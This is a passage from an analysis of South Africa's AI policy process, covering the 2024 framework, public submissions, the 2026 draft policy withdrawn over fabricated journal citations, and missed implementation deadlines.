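Law firms and the trade press mostly describe the framework as a continuation of earlier work. Baker McKenzie's *South Africa Advances in AI Innovation with a draft National Policy Framework* (2024) presents it as following from the summit, and Michalsons wrote that the April plan "sparked the dialogue". Mzekandaba (2025), in *Malatsi vows to finalise SA's AI policy*, called it the department's follow-up to the discussion document. They have the order of events right, but none names a proposal that the DCDT carried over from one text to the other.

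Acts Online's *Draft National Policy on Artificial Intelligence Progresses to Economic Cluster* (2026), a report on a February 2026 briefing to Parliament, makes the stronger claim that the discussion document informed the draft national policy. That policy came after the framework, so the claim does not show what went into the framework itself. Acts Online also writes that the DCDT had shared the discussion document "for public awareness", whereas Werksmans had understood its purpose as starting a discussion between the public and private sectors. If the department only wanted to inform people, it had little reason to collect and use their replies.

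Accounts from the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) suggest that the framework was a fresh start. *South Africa's Journey Toward A National AI Policy* (2026), which the department presented at an industry conference in February, reportedly traces the framework back to international benchmarking, a comparison of other countries' AI policies, in July 2024. Solly Malatsi became minister that month, after the May election. When the framework came out, TechCentral reported that the department credited "extensive international benchmarking" for it. Malatsi later told Mzekandaba that it was important "that we started with the framework" and then let society contribute.

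Mlindi Mashologu, a deputy director-general at the DCDT, told MPs in February 2026 that work had begun in the background in 2020, according to *Timeline for SA's national AI policy revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026). He mentioned the AI blueprint for Africa and the university hubs, and said that the framework drew on strategies from the Netherlands, Chile, Thailand, Norway and Rwanda and on the EU's AI Act. Mzekandaba's report of the briefing mentions neither the summit nor the discussion document. Mashologu's list of countries does not include Saudi Arabia, the source of much of the April text.

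The change of minister makes a fresh start plausible. Parliament's communications committee, in a report published by the Parliamentary Monitoring Group (PMG), counted three DCDT ministers between 2019 and 2024 and observed that new ones sometimes made sudden changes to the department's plans. Malatsi also came from a different party, the Democratic Alliance (DA), which had entered a coalition government after the election. The Bowmans lawyers Pretorius, Ongeso and colleagues (2024) thought he might push AI further because the DA's manifesto had promised to use it against cybercrime.

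But Mondli Gungubele, who had presented the discussion document, stayed on as deputy minister. In his first budget speech, *Communication and Digital Technologies Dept Budget Vote 2024/25*, Malatsi praised his predecessor for laying a solid foundation. If the benchmarking did begin in July, officials had at most six and a half weeks to finish it and write the framework. That is possible for such a short text, but they probably also used what they had learned from earlier work.

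The DCDT most likely kept its general aims and wrote a new document. None of these accounts explains what happened to the comments made at or after the summit.

### The futures triangle and the twelve pillars

The framework runs to about a dozen pages plus a list of references. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies organised its analysis around the "futures triangle", a method for working out which future is plausible by looking at three forces:

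- the "push of the present", such as fast technical progress, economic need, demand for better services and international pressure to adopt AI policies;
- the "pull of the future", meaning the aims of a transformed economy, social equity, sustainable development and leadership in Africa;
- the "weight of the past", such as unequal access to technology, inequalities rooted in historical injustice, slow institutions and outdated laws.

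The DCDT then considered the forces in pairs. For example, pressure to adopt AI quickly conflicts with the digital divide, because people without an internet connection cannot use online services. The department concluded that the country must invest in basic digital infrastructure for AI to be widely adopted. It reached a similar conclusion about education.

This analysis deals more with South African conditions than the imported targets did. Michalsons welcomed its recognition of historical inequality and unequal access, which the firm found missing from many AI policies in richer countries. Nathan-Ross Adams, an associate at the firm, had found the discussion document weak on this point. But the triangle contains no figures, even for the present pressures, which the DCDT described as "quantitative factors". The DCDT named job displacement as a risk but did not repeat its estimate of 9.7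 million exposed jobs.

Twelve "strategic pillars" follow the analysis, although the table of contents lists only nine. Four are about building up and using AI:

- talent, with AI in the curriculum from basic education to university;
- digital infrastructure, including supercomputers, mobile networks and fibre;
- research and innovation, with research centres and incentives for start-ups;
- AI in public administration.

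The other eight are safeguards: ethical guidelines, privacy, safety and security, transparency, fairness, human control, professional responsibility, and cultural and human values. Human control would include human oversight of critical decisions made with AI, especially generative AI. Professional responsibility would include a code of conduct and ethics training for AI practitioners.

The DCDT intended the pillars as non-binding guidance for the national policy and, through it, for later regulations and possibly an AI Act. The policy would also lead to separate strategies for sectors such as healthcare, education and finance. A hospital would therefore have to wait for at least two more documents to learn what the government expected of it.

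### What carried over

| Subject | Discussion document | August 2024 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Numerical targets for training, specialists and experts | AI in education and specialised training, without numbers |
| Infrastructure | 5G, and central computing power by 2027 | Supercomputing, 4G, 5G and fibre, without dates |
| Research | AI hubs and a language model centre | New research centres |
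| Government use | E-government and better public data systems | AI in administration, with guidelines |
| Ethics | Six principles | Eight of the twelve pillars |
| PC4IR | Source of the mandate | One entry in the reference list |
| Institutions | AIISA, advisory council and three offices | None of these |
| Deadlines | 2024 to 2028 | None |

The shared subjects are weak evidence that the DCDT based the framework on the discussion document. Almost any national AI policy covers skills, infrastructure and ethics, so officials could have arrived at the same headings by reading foreign strategies. A distinctive detail would be better evidence, like the misspelled name that appears in both the discussion document and the Saudi strategy. The framework shares no such detail with the discussion document.

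The framework's omission of the AIISA is harder to explain than its omission of the targets, because the targets were only proposals, while the institute and several of its hubs already existed. The DCDT proposed to "establish dedicated AI research centres" without explaining how they would relate to the hubs. The department had not abandoned the institute, however. *SA's National AI Policy framework under construction but promises much* (Tredger, 2025) reports that the DCDT official Dumisani Sondlo told a conference in February 2025 that the AIISA and the PC4IR could help keep people informed about AI.

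The DCDT also left out most of the future dangers listed in the discussion document, including dominant AI companies, autonomous vehicles and a loss of control that might threaten humanity. The framework's human control pillar deals with people's oversight of particular decisions, a much narrower problem than loss of control.

The framework's reference list improves on the discussion document's unsourced quotations. It names 12 works, including the PC4IR's report and general texts on AI. But the DCDT did not link them to particular statements, so readers still cannot tell which source supports which point.

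### Two releases and 32 submissions

Sources give different publication dates because the DCDT released the framework more than once. It circulated the text in mid-August 2024. Madondo's *The National AI Policy Framework* dates this release to 14 August, the day of TechCentral's report. The department wanted to finish formal consultations by the end of September, but Baker McKenzie noted that the department had set no deadline for written comments.

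The framework was also hard to find. Pretorius and colleagues noted that the DCDT had not published it on its official website, and they could not tell how or when the consultation would take place. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, later complained in its submission that the public could not easily get the text.

A formal release followed on 25 October, with comments due by 29 November. Fasken's *Disrupt or conform* (2024) and Engineering News' *Deadline looms for comments on framework* both give these dates, but Michalsons gives 16 October and 22 November. The DCDT may have announced the consultation and then postponed it by about a week.

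The department received 32 submissions on the framework, compared with more than 19,000 on a draft directive about ownership rules for telecommunications companies. That directive had become part of a public dispute over the satellite internet service Starlink. AI policy was less contentious, but 32 is still a small number for a policy meant to affect every part of the economy. The text was also hard to get, which probably reduced the number of submissions.

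Some of the comments clearly had an effect. In February 2025, Sondlo's presentation listed points from the public input, including a risk-based approach to privacy and links with the Cybercrimes Act and the Consumer Protection Act. The 2026 draft policy contains all of them. In the draft's explanatory note, the DCDT said it based the draft on the framework, the 32 submissions and consultations within government, but did not mention responses to the discussion document.

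### No plan for implementation

The main criticism of the framework is that it does not explain how the government would carry it out. Timcke and colleagues at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, called for clearer implementation plans. Under the digital infrastructure pillar, for example, the DCDT proposed to develop "robust supercomputing infrastructure" but did not give an owner, a budget or a date, although the discussion document had given a date.

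Lucien Pierce had criticised the discussion document for not allocating responsibility. The DCDT removed most of the detail instead of assigning each task to a public body. The August framework is easier to read and contains fewer doubtful promises. It also gives people less to comment on, because few would object to better skills or fairer AI until they knew what the government would spend and what it would require of them.

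Cost and capacity affect which policy makes sense, so officials cannot leave them entirely until later. A promise to teach AI in every school, for example, depends on whether there are teachers to do it. The DCDT can fairly reply that a framework comes before officials assign budgets and responsibilities. Ashlin Perumall, a partner at Baker McKenzie, also described the policy as being at a very early stage.

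The DCDT's framework proposes common practices for handling data in the public and private sectors, but it does not mention the Data and Cloud Policy. Several critics had noticed the same gap in April.

### The 2026 draft and its withdrawal

In October 2025 Malatsi said that his department had finished reviewing the comments. Cabinet approved a draft policy for public comment in March 2026, and the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) gazetted it on 10 April. The *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) uses the futures triangle again and keeps all twelve pillars as "building blocks" under six new pillars. It adds two blocks, one on start-ups and small businesses and the other on global collaboration.

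Some ideas from the discussion document reappeared in the draft policy, including the AIISA, its hubs and a way to measure the country's AI maturity. The draft also proposed several new bodies, among them an AI regulator, an ethics board and an ombudsperson, and called for putting the Data and Cloud Policy into effect. It scheduled the final policy for the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days before the draft was published.

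News24 then discovered that the draft cited academic journals that do not exist. Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April and said that the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) dates the formal notice to 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments.

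Two officials were on precautionary suspension by late May, and a new seven-member panel was to revise the text and replace the flawed citations (Polity, 2026, *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*). At that point the DCDT planned to take the new version to Cabinet by November and to the public by January 2027 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy*). The timetable soon slipped, and in September Malatsi promised a new draft by March (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). A month later, van Rooyen reported that it was due before Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment to follow (2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*).

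In late November the officials rewriting the policy told MPs that they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The parliamentary committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. Passing one before the government adopted a policy would reverse the order the DCDT had planned.

### The deadlines of 2024

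The DCDT did not set up the AI Expert Advisory Council in 2024. Gungubele only named a task force to help choose its members, although Engineering News later reported that the department had established the council in April. The closest equivalent is the expert panel that Malatsi appointed in 2026, which has the narrower job of fixing one policy rather than giving general advice on AI.

The department also missed its 2025 deadline for ethics rules and AI standards, which officials still described as future work in February 2026. The outcome for the 11 hubs is less clear because the 2026 draft mentions hubs at several institutions but gives no total. The draft also calls for a review of the AIISA's mandate and for sufficient funding, which suggests that the network had not grown as planned.

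Regulation of AI applications was due in 2026. In February of that year, even before the withdrawal, officials did not expect to finish the regulations until 2027/28. The deadlines for central computing power in 2027 and a language model centre in 2028 have not passed, but no adopted AI policy commits the government to either.
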